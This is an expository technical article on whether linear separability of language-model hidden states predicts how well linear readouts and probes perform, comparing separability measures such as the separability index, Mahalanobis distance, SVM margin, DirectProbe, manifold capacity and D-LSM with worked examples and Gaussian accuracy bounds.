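# Does Linear Separability in a Language Model's Hidden States Predict How Well a Linear Readout Performs?

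## What are hidden states, linear readouts and linear separability?

Linear separability is a property of labelled points in space. Two groups of points in a plane are linearly separable if a straight line can separate one group completely from the other. In three dimensions the line becomes a plane, and in higher dimensions it becomes a hyperplane, the equivalent of a plane in those dimensions. In research on language models, the points are hidden states, the lists of numbers that a model computes while turning text into a prediction. The labels are whatever a researcher wants to read off the hidden states, such as whether a sentence is grammatical or a request is harmful. A linear readout is about the simplest classifier for these points. It computes weighted sums of the numbers in a hidden state and compares them.

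Engineers care about this because linear readouts need little extra computation. A model computes hidden states anyway when it processes a text, and a linear classifier on top of the frozen model adds very little work. Some filters for malicious requests use linear readouts, as do some routers, which decide which model should answer a query. *TRINITY* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) puts a linear readout on a small language model to choose among seven larger ones. If class separation predicted a readout's accuracy, engineers could pick a model or a layer before training a readout.

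Researchers also draw conclusions about the models themselves. In *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, Li and Kim (2026) test whether grammatical and ungrammatical sentences are separated in a model's vector space. They want evidence about grammatical knowledge that does not rely on the probabilities a model assigns to sentences, because those probabilities also depend on word frequency and plausibility.

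### From a text to a score

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a starting vector from a lookup table. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes how a transformer, the usual design, updates each vector as a running sum. Each layer adds the output of an attention block, which brings in information from the token's own position and earlier ones, and the output of a feedforward block, which uses only that token's vector. The hidden state is a token's vector after a given layer.

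One text therefore yields many hidden states, and anyone training a readout has to choose which to use. The last token of the prompt is a common choice because its vector can contain information from all the tokens before it. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) uses the last token's vector before the first layer and after each of the model's 28 layers, which gives 29 vectors of 2,048 numbers for each question.

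A linear readout turns one hidden state *h* into one score per class:

*z* = *Wh* + *b*

Here *W* is a table of weights with one row for each class and one column for each coordinate of *h*. With a hidden state of 1,024 numbers and seven classes, *W* has 7 × 1,024 = 7,168 weights. *b* holds one constant per class, though some readouts omit it. The readout scores each class by multiplying every coordinate by that class's weight for it, adding up the products and adding the constant. It predicts the class with the highest score. Many readouts also convert the scores into probabilities with a function called softmax, which doesn't change their order.

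Only differences between scores affect the prediction. Classes 1 and 2 tie where (*w*₁ − *w*₂)·*h* + *b*₁ − *b*₂ = 0. This equation defines a hyperplane, so the boundaries of a linear readout are always flat. Because only differences matter, adding the same vector to every row of *W* changes no prediction, as *Exact Natarajan Dimension of Homogeneous Multiclass Linear Predictors* (2026) points out. One row can therefore be set to zero, which leaves 6,144 weights to choose in the seven-class readout.

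### Heads, probes and the output layer

The same formula has three uses. The first is the output layer (also called the unembedding), a linear readout that every language model of this kind contains. It maps the last hidden state to a score for each token in the vocabulary. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026) lists Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, as having hidden states of 1,024 numbers and a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens. Its output layer therefore has about 155.6 million weights, roughly a quarter of the whole model. The model also uses these weights as the lookup table for its starting vectors.

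A head is a linear readout trained on hidden states for a particular task. The router of Xu and colleagues has a head beside the output layer of this same small model. The head uses 7,168 weights to score the seven candidate models and 3,072 more for three roles the chosen model can play.

A probe may have the same shape and training procedure as a head, but researchers use it to measure what the hidden states contain. They freeze the language model, train the probe on labelled hidden states, and treat its accuracy as the measurement. According to *On the data requirements of probing* (2022), a probe should quantify how easy a property is to decode. A head only has to be accurate on the real-world queries it receives, whatever the reason, but researchers need to know why a probe is accurate before they can draw conclusions about the hidden states.

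The name "linear probe" goes back to *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), which compares probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. In ResNet-50, one of the image classifiers it studied, a probe on the raw pixels got 99% of validation images wrong, and the error fell at almost every layer, to 31% after the last block. In language research, *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces the idea to studies from 2015 that trained classifiers on word vectors.

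Two linear readouts can give different predictions from the same hidden state. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) shows this with the prompt "The keys to the cabinet" and an early training checkpoint of the open model Pythia-1B. The checkpoint's output layer scores "is" above "are", but the output layer from the end of training, applied to the same hidden state, ranks "are" first. A readout's accuracy therefore depends on both the hidden states and the readout's weights, and a poor result may be due to the weights.

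### When are classes linearly separable?

A finite set of points with two labels is linearly separable if some hyperplane divides the two groups without error. Equivalently, the smallest convex shapes that enclose the two groups do not touch. The standard example of a set that is not linearly separable is the four corners of a square, with opposite corners sharing a label. The diagonals connecting the matching corners cross, so no line can separate the two pairs.

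*Benign Overfitting in Multiclass Classification* (2021) compares two definitions of linear separability for more than two classes. Under the multiclass definition, some *W* gives every point a higher score for its own class than for any other. The one-against-all definition is stricter: for each class, some hyperplane must separate it from all the others. For example, if three classes lie at −1, 0 and 1 on a line, the scores −*x* − ½, 0 and *x* − ½ pick the right class at each point, but no single threshold separates the middle point from both neighbours. *Bandit Multiclass Linear Classification* (2019) shows that the two definitions agree for two classes but can differ for three or more. A readout picks the class with the highest score, so the multiclass definition is the relevant one for its accuracy.

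A finite set, however, is only a sample from a distribution, which covers all the texts that might arrive, with their labels and frequencies. Classes in a distribution usually overlap. Suppose two equally frequent classes form bell curves of equal width along a line, with their centres two standard deviations apart. Any cut leaves some of each class on the wrong side, and the best cut, halfway between the centres, classifies about 84% correctly. Four points sampled from these curves may well be separable by luck, even though the distribution is not. The useful quantity for a distribution is the best linear accuracy, the highest accuracy that any linear readout could reach on all of it. Researchers can't observe this number directly on real text, so they estimate it from readouts trained on samples.

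Hidden states can contain information even when the best linear accuracy is low. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) constructs an extreme case in which whole numbers lie along a line so that their last digits keep alternating. A linear readout with one score per digit can divide the line into at most ten intervals, predicting a single digit in each, but every long interval contains all ten digits in nearly equal shares. For 1,000 numbers, its accuracy cannot exceed 10.9%, compared with 10% for guessing, although a lookup table from position to last digit would always be correct.

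Something similar happens in trained networks. In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) trained a small transformer with a nonlinear head on division modulo 97. In some runs, the head reached about 95% accuracy on validation data, while a linear probe on the same hidden states reached about 20%.

### Which part of the question is true by definition?

A set of points is linearly separable exactly when some *W* (with constants, if needed) gives every point the highest score for its own class, which makes *W* a linear readout with 100% accuracy on the set. This equivalence follows from the definitions and needs no experiment. A study that measures separability by the accuracy of a linear classifier, and then finds that separability is associated with linear accuracy, may therefore have compared a quantity with itself. Alain and Bengio acknowledge the connection, writing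 that their probes "only measure the level of linear separability" at a layer.

The question becomes substantive when separability means a score computed without the readout, for example from the distances between class centres. Such a score reduces the arrangement of thousands of points in 1,024 dimensions to one number. Whether that number still determines the best linear accuracy, or even ranks tasks in the right order, depends on what information is lost.

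A readout's training accuracy is its accuracy on the examples used to set its weights, and its held-out accuracy is its accuracy on examples not used in training. In 1,024 dimensions, the two can differ greatly. If there are no more training examples than coordinates, and no example is a weighted sum of the others, a linear readout can fit any labels, even ones assigned by coin toss. Alain and Bengio warned that a probe flexible enough to fit random labels would give meaningless measurements.

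Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report in *RAPTOR* that labelled hidden states in probing studies are often nearly linearly separable because there are few examples and many dimensions. Yet the held-out accuracy of their probes varied widely by task. On Llama-3.1-70B, at the layer that did best on validation data, accuracy was 96.5% for sarcastic headlines and 79.0% for hate speech, a difference that near-separability of the training examples would not have predicted.

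All of this concerns held-out examples from the same source as the training examples. Accuracy can drop drastically on data from other sources. *False Sense of Security* (2025) reports results for probes that detect malicious requests from a model's hidden states. With Gemma-3-4b-it, a probe had 99.6% accuracy on data like its training data but 29.5% on HarmBench, a different collection of harmful requests. With the larger Gemma-3-27b-it, the figures were 100.0% and 16.5%. The classes in the original data were almost perfectly separable in both models, but this did not predict the probes' accuracy on HarmBench.

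A likely cause of such failures is a confound, which is a property, such as prompt format, that varies with the label in the data and can produce separability by itself. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026), three supposed modes of reasoning were perfectly separable, but only because the examples of each mode came in a different format. A head that relies on a confound stays accurate on new data as long as the confound still matches the label.

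"Separability predicts performance" can mean three things. The weakest claim is that well-separated classes are associated with high accuracy on held-out data of the same kind. A stronger claim is that this also holds on other data, where the confounds may have changed. The strongest is that separability shows that the model represents the task itself. Even good accuracy on other data would not establish this because, as Belinkov points out, a probe can detect a correlation between hidden states and a property that the model does not use in its own predictions. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* likewise treats accuracy above the baseline as evidence of a separating hyperplane, and treats whether the model uses the corresponding direction as a separate question.

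An old result shows how much the first claim differs from the third. Alain and Bengio placed probes in a network for handwritten digits before training, when all its weights were random. The network had learned nothing about digits, but its layers still made them easier to separate, and the probes' error on test images fell from 8% to 2% across those layers.

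## How is separability measured?

The common separability measures can give completely different results for the same points, mainly because a change of coordinates affects them differently. For example, if class A contains (1, 1) and (1, −1), and class B contains (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), the vertical line through the origin separates the classes. Multiplying each point's second coordinate by ten moves the points to (±1, ±10), and the same line still separates them.

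An affine map sends each point *x* to *Mx* + *c*. Examples include stretching an axis, rotating, shifting and rescaling. If *M* is invertible, a linear readout with weights *W* can undo the map by using *WM*⁻¹ instead and adjusting its constants, so that every point gets the same scores as before. Such a map therefore cannot make separable classes inseparable or change the best linear accuracy, but it can still change several separability scores.

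### Scatter around the class centres

The separability index compares the distances between class centres with the spread inside the classes. Write *m* for the mean of all points, *m*ₖ for the mean of class *k* and *n*ₖ for the number of points in it. Then:

between-class scatter = Σₖ *n*ₖ‖*m*ₖ − *m*‖²

within-class scatter = Σₖ Σᵢ ‖*x*ᵢ − *m*ₖ‖², with *i* running over the points in class *k*

index = between / (between + within)

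Many papers write the two kinds of scatter as matrices, whose traces are these sums. In the example, the class centres are (1, 0) and (−1, 0) and the overall mean is (0, 0), so the between-class scatter is 4. Each point lies one unit from its own centre, so the within-class scatter is also 4 and the index is 4/8 = 0.50. After the stretch, each point is ten units from its centre. The within-class scatter rises to 400 and the index falls to 4/404, about 0.01, although the classes are still perfectly separable.

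Fisher's ratio in its simplest form is the between-class scatter divided by the within-class scatter. It contains the same information as the index, because a ratio *r* corresponds to an index of *r*/(1 + *r*). In the example, the ratio falls from 1 to 0.01. Both scores take little compute because they need only the labels and the means. Shifting or rotating the points, or multiplying all coordinates by the same number, changes neither score.

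Researchers often standardise hidden states first, dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation. This would undo the stretch in the example and bring the index back to 0.50. But if the stretched points were also rotated by 45 degrees, both coordinates would have the same standard deviation, so standardising would leave the index at 0.01.

The silhouette score uses distances between individual points. For a point *i*, let *a* be its average distance to the other points in its class and *b* its average distance to the points of the nearest other class. The point's score is (*b* − *a*)/max(*a*, *b*), and the average over all points lies between −1 and 1. The score can be negative even when classes don't overlap, although Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) write in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* that negative values reflect overlapping clusters. In the example, the stretch lowers the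 score from 0.17 to −0.45 without causing any overlap. The nearest neighbour of (1, 10) is now (−1, 10), which belongs to the other class.

### Distances measured in units of spread

The Mahalanobis distance allows for the fact that classes may be wide in some directions and narrow in others. For two classes it is:

Δ = √[(*m*_A − *m*_B)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*m*_A − *m*_B)]

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the points around their own class centres. In one dimension, Δ is the distance between the centres divided by the standard deviation within the classes, so two equally wide bell curves with centres two standard deviations apart have Δ = 2.

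In the four-point example, Δ is infinite because points in the same class do not differ along the first axis. Replacing each point with two points, half a unit to its left and right, makes Δ finite. The within-class standard deviation along the first axis is then 0.5, so Δ = 2/0.5 = 4. Stretching the second axis leaves Δ at 4, while the index of these eight points drops from 0.44 to 0.01. No invertible affine map changes Δ, because its effects on Σ and on the gap between the centres cancel out.

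Linear discriminant analysis, which also goes back to Fisher, turns this idea into a classifier. It looks for the direction *ω* along which the between-class scatter is largest relative to the within-class scatter:

maximum over *ω* of (*ω*ᵀ*S*_b *ω*)/(*ω*ᵀ*S*_w *ω*)

*S*_b and *S*_w are the between-class and within-class scatter matrices. With two classes, the direction that maximizes the ratio of between-class to within-class scatter is Σ⁻¹(*m*_A − *m*_B), and if the classes are equally large, the maximum is Δ²/4. Papers use the name "Fisher's ratio" for both this maximum and the ratio of traces, which can cause confusion. For the eight points, the ratio of traces is 0.80 and the maximum is 4. After the stretch, the ratio of traces falls to 0.01 while the maximum stays at 4.

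The drawback of the invariance is that it requires an estimate of Σ, which has 524,800 distinct entries when hidden states have 1,024 coordinates. If there are fewer examples than coordinates, there is almost always some direction in which the classes have no internal spread, and Δ is then infinite whatever the labels are. The usual remedy is to add a small constant to the diagonal of Σ, which makes the score finite but no longer exactly invariant. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023) also object, in *Understanding Deep Neural Networks via Linear Separability of Hidden Layers*, that class means are sensitive to outliers and that repeating the calculation throughout training takes a lot of computation.

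### Support vector machines

A linear support vector machine (SVM) is a classifier that uses the boundary with the widest gap around it. For separable classes labelled *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, it finds the smallest weight vector *w* for which *yᵢ*(*w*·*xᵢ* + *b*) ≥ 1 at every point. The distance from the boundary to the nearest points, called the margin, is 1/‖*w*‖. In the example, *w* = (1, 0) and the margin is 1, both before and after the stretch. Multiplying all the coordinates by ten raises the margin from 1 to 10 but leaves the index unchanged. Shrinking only the first axis tenfold reduces the margin from 1 to 0.1. Shifts and rotations don't change the margin.

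If the classes overlap, no boundary meets all these conditions. The SVM then allows violations but penalises them, and the total violation can serve as a separability score. More often, researchers report the SVM's accuracy on held-out examples. Held-out accuracy is what users of a readout care about, but it also depends on the training procedure. An affine map that leaves the best possible linear accuracy unchanged can still change the trained SVM, because the penalty on large weights depends on the scale of the coordinates. Some classifiers also depend on their initialisation. Zhou and Srikumar (2021) found in *DIRECTPROBE* that the accuracy of one classifier varied by as much as 8% between training runs on a task about the meanings of prepositions.

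Using a linear SVM's accuracy to explain a linear head's accuracy is circular, because the SVM is itself a linear readout. Suppose a researcher measures the separability of ten tasks by SVM accuracy and finds that a linear head trained on the same hidden states and labels does best on the most separable tasks. This shows only that two ways of training a linear readout tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks. The correlation would appear whether the tasks were easy because the class centres were far apart, because a confound predicted the label, or because there were plenty of training examples.

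Xu and colleagues use SVM accuracy in this way to measure the separability of their router's hidden states. In one analysis, the labels are the router's choices among candidate models. A linear head produced those choices, so the SVM's accuracy in that analysis measures how well one linear readout can reproduce another's outputs.

SVM accuracy is a good estimate of what a head could achieve, so an engineer may not need to train one. It can also be real evidence if the SVM and the head differ in an important way, for example if the SVM is trained on data from one source and the head has to work on data from another. But it cannot be independent evidence that the geometry of the hidden states determines how well linear readouts perform.

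### Convex hulls, clusters and pairs

Zhou and Srikumar designed DirectProbe to study hidden states without choosing a classifier. It starts with every example as its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters that have the same label. It rejects a merge if the convex hull of the new cluster, the smallest convex shape containing it, would overlap a cluster with a different label. When no more merges are possible, it compares the number of clusters with the number of labels.

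In the four-point example, DirectProbe merges the two A points and then the two B points. This leaves two clusters for two labels, which means the classes are linearly separable. The stretch doesn't change this result. If opposite corners of the square share a label instead, DirectProbe can join one pair along a diagonal, but joining the other pair would cross that diagonal, so three clusters remain for two labels.

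With three or more labels, a cluster count that matches the number of labels shows that every pair of classes is separable, but not that a single linear readout can separate them all at once. For example, three long, thin classes arranged like a pinwheel, each ending close to the side of the next, can be separable in pairs even though no single *W* works for all three. A few points that are hard to separate can also raise the count steeply. For one model, Zhou and Srikumar counted 1,487 clusters for 17 parts of speech, although a linear SVM correctly classified 99.97% of the training examples.

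DirectProbe depends on linear classifiers more than its aim suggests. It tests whether two hulls overlap by using a linear programme to look for a hyperplane between them, which would be a linear classifier that makes no errors. It also reports the smallest distance between hulls with different labels (2 in the example), which it computes by training a linear SVM and doubling the margin.

Zhang and colleagues instead use pairs of points, subtracting every B point from every A point. The classes are linearly separable exactly when all these differences lie on one side of some hyperplane through zero. The score is the largest share of the differences that a hyperplane through zero can put on one side. It is 1 for the four points before and after the stretch, and invertible affine maps do not change it. Computing the score exactly is NP-hard, meaning no efficient method is known, so they approximate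 it.

This score can be higher than the accuracy of any linear classifier on the same points. For example, if the B points are at 0, 1 and 3 on a line and the A points are at 2, 4 and 5, the A point is larger in eight of the nine A-B pairs, so the score is 0.89. The best threshold classifies only five of the six points correctly, an accuracy of 0.83. Zhang and colleagues state as a theorem that the score never exceeds the best linear accuracy on the same points, but these six points are a counterexample.

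### Manifold capacity

Manifold capacity measures how few dimensions are enough to separate the classes. A "manifold" here is the set of hidden states that share a label. Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky developed the general theory in *Classification and Geometry of General Perceptual Manifolds* (2017), and *Emergence of Separable Manifolds in Deep Language Representations* (2020) applied it to language models.

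The idea is to project the points onto a few randomly chosen dimensions and check whether a boundary through the origin still separates the classes. If *N*\* is the typical number of dimensions needed and *P* is the number of classes, the capacity is:

α = *P*/*N*\*

In the four-point example, projecting the points onto a random line through the origin puts the two classes on opposite sides of zero half the time. After the stretch, this happens only 6% of the time.

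Trying many projections is slow, so researchers use a formula. Chun, Polo and Chung (2026), in *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models*, apply it to two classes. They reverse the sign of every point in one class and take the cone of all weighted sums of the resulting points, with no negative weights. They then draw a random vector *t*, whose coordinates are independent standard normal numbers, and find Π(*t*), the point in the cone closest to *t*. Averaging over many draws gives:

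*N*\* = average of ‖Π(*t*)‖²

A random vector *t* has only a small projection Π(*t*) onto a narrow cone, so *N*\* is small. If the cone fills the whole space, Π(*t*) equals *t* and *N*\* equals the number of dimensions.

Reversing the signs of the B points in the example puts them on top of the A points, at (1, 1) and (1, −1). The cone is the 90-degree wedge between these two directions, so *N*\* = 1 and α = 2. The stretch widens the wedge to about 169 degrees, which raises *N*\* to 1.44 and lowers α to 1.39. Counting dimensions directly would give averages of 1.5 and 1.94, so the formula is only a rough substitute in a plane. *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (Chou, Le and colleagues, 2025) reports that the difference between the two versions of capacity shrinks in proportion to 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of coordinates.

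Stretching the points can therefore change their capacity. Shifting them can too, because the boundary has to pass through the origin. Moving all four points ten units to the right reduces α from 2 to 1, although a readout with a constant term would separate them as easily as before. Rotating the points or scaling them uniformly has no effect. *Untangling in Invariant Speech Recognition* (2020) explains that capacity depends on the size of a class relative to the distance of its centre from the origin. Chou and colleagues contrast capacity, which is an average over random projections, with the SVM margin, which describes the worst case because it depends on the points nearest the boundary.

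Chun and colleagues point out that the formula has no free parameters and needs no split into training and test data. Its result does depend on the number of examples, however. If 256 hidden states were all at right angles to one another, *N*\* would be 128 and α about 0.016 for any labels, even random ones. A linear classifier's training accuracy would also be the same for real and random classes, at 100%.

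### Counting the points that cannot be excluded

The directional linear separability measure, or D-LSM, is the work of Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations*. It treats one class as the target and requires every target sample to lie on the same side of a flat boundary. It then counts the competing samples that end up on that side even with the best possible boundary. With *A* as the target and *B* as the competing class:

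*s*(*A*, *B*) = 1 − (smallest number of *B* samples on *A*'s side)/(number of *A* samples)

The score is 1 exactly when the classes are linearly separable, as they are in the four-point example before and after the stretch. For the six points on a line, any boundary that puts all three A points on one side also puts one B point there, so the score is 1 − 1/3 = 0.67.

Swapping the target and competitor classes can change the score. If the target is a single point at 0 and the competitors are at −1 and 1, one competitor is always included with the target, and the score is 0. If the two outer points are the target instead, the middle point is included, and the score is 0.5. Scores can also be negative. With 200 equally large classes, one of which is the target, the lowest possible score is −198.

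Wei and colleagues prove that D-LSM does not change under any injective affine map, meaning one that never sends two different points to the same place. This holds even when the map leads into a space with more dimensions, as many neural network layers do. Every boundary in the original space has a counterpart in the new space that puts the same samples on the same sides, and the reverse holds for every boundary that divides the samples. The smallest possible count is therefore the same in both spaces. The separability index is not guaranteed to stay the same, as its fall from 0.50 to 0.01 shows.

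Because D-LSM must keep every target sample, a single mislabelled example can reduce the score to 0. Suppose 1,000 target samples and 1,000 competing samples lie on a line, perfectly separated except for one target sample that lies beyond all the competing samples. Any boundary that keeps all the target samples also keeps all the competing ones, so the score is 0, even though a linear classifier could still get 1,999 of the 2,000 samples right.

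Finding the best boundary is also hard in practice. Wei and colleagues search for good boundaries with an optimiser, which can underestimate the score but not overestimate it. An estimate of 1 therefore proves that the classes are separable, but a lower estimate may just mean that the search missed a better boundary. Wei and colleagues also tested the invariance on a vision transformer by carrying boundaries across its layers' affine maps, and only 84 of 7.2 billion sample placements changed.

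### Why t-SNE and UMAP plots are not measurements

Papers often illustrate separability with t-SNE or UMAP plots, which show high-dimensional points in a plane. t-SNE converts the distances between points into probabilities that they are neighbours, then arranges points in the plane to match those probabilities as closely as possible. UMAP is also designed to preserve neighbourhoods. Neither method searches for a flat boundary in the original space, and a line between two clusters in the plot generally does not correspond to one.

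Bergam and colleagues prove that adding the same amount to every squared distance between points does not change which plots t-SNE can produce. The same plot can therefore come from strongly separated clusters or from clusters with almost no separation.

The same result shows that one cannot tell from a t-SNE plot whether classes are linearly separable. For example, the four corners of a square are not linearly separable when opposite corners share a label. Adding four coordinates, one per point, each equal to 1 for its own point and 0 for the others, makes the points linearly separable under any labeling. But this increases every squared distance between two points by 2, so the possible t-SNE plots stay the same.

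Plots can also fail to show clusters that exist in the data. Bergam and colleagues made two clear clusters disappear from a t-SNE plot by adding a single point at the mean of the data. *T-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data* (Yang, Chen and Corander, 2021) gives real datasets whose clusters t-SNE fails to show, even after tuning. The proofs by Bergam and colleagues do not cover UMAP, but the researchers cite experiments by Chari and Pachter in which both t-SNE and UMAP often distorted neighbourhoods and clusters.

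Principal component analysis (PCA) is a linear projection, so if a line separates the classes in a PCA plot, a hyperplane separates them in the original space. Classes that overlap in the plot may still be linearly separable in the original space, because the plot may omit the direction that separates them.

### The measures side by side

The example column gives each score for the four points before and after the second axis is stretched tenfold.

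| Measure | What it computes | Example | Unchanged by | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separability index | Between-class scatter / total scatter | 0.50 → 0.01 | Shifts, rotations, uniform scaling | Class means |
| Fisher's ratio (traces) | Between-class scatter / within-class scatter | 1.00 → 0.01 | Shifts, rotations, uniform scaling | Class means |
| Silhouette score | Distances to own class and nearest other class | 0.17 → −0.45 | Shifts, rotations, uniform scaling | All pairwise distances |
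| Mahalanobis distance | Gap between centres in units of within-class spread | Infinite → infinite | Invertible affine maps | Covariance estimate; more examples than coordinates |
| SVM margin | Distance from boundary to nearest points | 1 → 1 | Shifts, rotations | Separable classes and a trained SVM |
| Linear SVM accuracy | Share of points classified correctly | 100% → 100% (training) | No general guarantee once training is involved | A trained SVM; held-out data to test generalisation |
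| DirectProbe cluster count | Same-label clusters whose hulls avoid other labels | 2 → 2 | Invertible affine maps, if every pair of classes is separable | Many linear programmes |
| Pair-counting score | Largest share of A − B differences on one side | 1 → 1 | Invertible affine maps | Approximate search |
| Manifold capacity | *P*/*N*\* | 2.00 → 1.39 | Rotations, uniform scaling | Projections of random vectors onto a cone |
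| D-LSM | Competing samples that no target-keeping boundary excludes | 1 → 1 | Injective affine maps | A search that gives a lower bound |

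## Does a separability score determine the best accuracy a linear readout can reach?

Even with unlimited training data, so that the class means, covariances and best weights are known, a separability score determines the best linear accuracy only if the classes have a particular shape. In the standard example, two equally common classes are both Gaussian (bell curves in many dimensions), with different means and the same covariance Σ.

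### Two Gaussian classes with the same covariance

Take any weight vector *w* that points roughly from class B towards class A, and compute *w*·*h* for every hidden state *h*. A weighted sum of Gaussian coordinates is also Gaussian, so each class becomes a bell curve on a line. The two centres are *w*·(*m*_A − *m*_B) apart, and both curves have standard deviation √(*w*ᵀΣ*w*). The best threshold is halfway between the centres. A point gets the wrong label only if it strays from its own centre towards the other by more than half the gap, so:

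accuracy of *w* = Φ( *w*·(*m*_A − *m*_B) / (2√(*w*ᵀΣ*w*)) )

Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *x*. The fraction inside the brackets is largest for *w* = Σ⁻¹(*m*_A − *m*_B), the direction that linear discriminant analysis finds. There it equals half the Mahalanobis distance Δ, which gives:

best linear accuracy = Φ(Δ/2)

Fang, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *Pivotal Estimation of Linear Discriminant Analysis in High Dimensions*, state the same result as an error rate, Φ(−Δ/2). Accuracy is therefore 69.1% at a distance Δ of 1, 84.1% at 2, and 97.7% at 4.

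If two classes are Gaussian with equal covariances, the best possible classifier is a linear readout. *Exponential Family Discriminant Analysis* (2026) gives the log odds between them as a weighted sum of the coordinates plus a constant. The squared terms in the two Gaussian formulas cancel because the covariances are equal.

The formula holds only when the classes are equally common. If 90% of examples belong to one class, a readout that always predicts that class is right 90% of the time, even if Δ is zero.

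### From the distance to the index

The separability index can replace Δ if the classes also have the same spread in every direction. Suppose the within-class variance is σ² along each of *d* directions. The centres are then Δσ apart, and each lies Δσ/2 from the overall mean. The between-class variance is Δ²σ²/4 and the within-class variance is *d*σ². The σ² cancels, so the index, written here as *J*, is:

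*J* = (Δ²/4) / (Δ²/4 + *d*)

Solving for Δ gives the accuracy in terms of the index:

best linear accuracy = Φ( √(*dJ*/(1 − *J*)) )

For a fixed *d*, the index and the accuracy rise together, and the index ranks tasks perfectly.

However, the index depends heavily on the number of dimensions. With Δ = 4, the best linear accuracy is 97.7% in any number of dimensions, but the index is 0.67 if *d* = 2 and only 0.004 if *d* = 1,024. The 1,022 extra directions contain only noise, and a readout can give them zero weight, whereas the index adds up the variance in all of them. In 1,024 dimensions, the accuracy rises from 84.4% to 99.9% as the index goes from 0.001 to 0.01, so a readout can be almost perfect even when the index looks negligible. Using the index to compare models with hidden states of different sizes is also unfair, because Δ = 4 gives an index of 0.001 in 4,096 dimensions, about a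 quarter of its value in 1,024.

### The direction of the spread

Real classes rarely spread equally in all directions, and the index does not depend on the direction of the spread. In each row below, two Gaussian classes in a plane have centres 2 apart and a total within-class variance of 2. The between-class variance is 1, so the index is always 1/3.

| Variance along the line between centres | Variance across it | Correlation between the two | Δ | Best linear accuracy |
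|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 0 | 6.32 | 99.9% |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.00 | 84.1% |
| 1.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 1.45 | 76.6% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 4.59 | 98.9% |

The first three rows differ only in how much of the spread lies along the line between the class centres. The last row has the same variance along that line as the second, but its accuracy is nearly 15 points higher. The second coordinate alone carries no information about the class, but it is correlated with the noise in the first, so a readout can remove most of that noise by subtracting 0.9 times the second coordinate from the first. A readout that only compares distances to the two centres cannot do this, and its accuracy stays at 84.1%.

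The index sets a lower limit on the best accuracy. The variance in any one direction cannot exceed the total, so Δ² ≥ 4*J*/(1 − *J*). For Gaussian classes with the same covariance, an index of 1/3 guarantees an accuracy of at least 76.0%. The index sets no upper limit below 100%, because the spread along the line between the centres can shrink towards zero while the spread perpendicular to it grows to keep the total the same. An index of 0.004 is compatible with any accuracy from 52.5% upwards.

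Luthra, Salunkhe and Galanti (2026), in *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning*, studied image models trained without labels. They divided within-class variance by the squared distance between class centres, measuring the variance both in all directions and only along the line between the centres. Over training, the ratio along that line fell from roughly 0.5–2 to 0.03–0.13, while the ratio for all directions fell only modestly. A score based on total variance would miss most of this improvement.

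### Classes with the same centre

The index and Δ are both zero when the class means coincide, but a good linear readout can still exist. Suppose class A takes the value +1 with probability 0.9 and −9 otherwise, while class B takes −1 with probability 0.9 and +9 otherwise. Both means are 0 and both variances are 9. The formula Φ(Δ/2) gives an accuracy of 50%, but a threshold at 0 is right 90% of the time. The classes have equal variances, so the formula fails only because they are not Gaussian. The few points at −9 and +9 bring both means to zero, but most points in each class are still on the correct side of the threshold.

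The usual training methods would not find this threshold. Logistic regression, a common way to train probes, adjusts the weights to minimise an average penalty for poor predictions. At zero weights, the slope of that penalty is proportional to the difference between the class means, which is zero. The penalty is convex, or bowl-shaped, so a point with zero slope is its minimum. Even with unlimited data, logistic regression therefore returns zero weights and gives every point the same score, as does least squares. In this example, an index of zero matches what ordinary training achieves but understates the best linear accuracy.

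The class means also coincide in the XOR pattern, where opposite corners of a square share a label. With a tight cluster at each corner (±1, ±1), a plot looks clean and the silhouette score is 0.29, well above the −0.45 of the perfectly separable stretched points in the previous section. But the best line only separates one corner from the other three, which gives 75% accuracy, and logistic regression again returns zero weights and does no better than guessing. The sign of the product of the two coordinates would identify the class every time. A linear readout with four outputs could also name the cluster every time, so the difficulty comes from how the labels are arranged among the clusters.

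### What each score guarantees

For two equally common classes, the table gives the best linear accuracy that follows from each score. If the classes have different covariances, Σ in the formula for Δ is their average.

| Shape of the classes | From Δ | From the index *J* |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, same covariance, equal spread in *d* directions | Exactly Φ(Δ/2) | Exactly Φ(√(*dJ*/(1 − *J*))) |
| Gaussian, same covariance | Exactly Φ(Δ/2) | At least Φ(√(*J*/(1 − *J*))) |
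| Gaussian, different covariances | At least Φ(Δ/2) | At least Φ(√(*J*/(1 − *J*))) |
| Any shape with finite variance | At least Δ²/(Δ² + 4) | At least *J* |

In the Gaussian case, different covariances can raise the best accuracy but not lower it, because the threshold can move towards the narrower class. For two classes on a line with centres 2 apart and variances of 0.1 and 1.9, the average variance is 1, so the formula gives 84.1%, but the best threshold reaches 90.8%.

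The last row follows from Cantelli's inequality, which limits how often any random quantity can fall far to one side of its mean. Luthra and colleagues use it to bound the error of a readout that picks the nearest class centre, and they prove that no bound based only on means and variances can have a better leading constant. Dropping the Gaussian assumption weakens the guarantee considerably, from 97.7% to 80% at Δ = 4. The guarantee from the index becomes useless below 0.5, since guessing does as well.

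Wei and colleagues prove that D-LSM, which requires keeping every target sample, is also only a lower limit on the best linear accuracy for the same points. They show that the two are equal only if the classes are separable. In the +1/−9 example, with ten points from each class in exact proportion, D-LSM is only 0.1, while the best linear accuracy is 90%.

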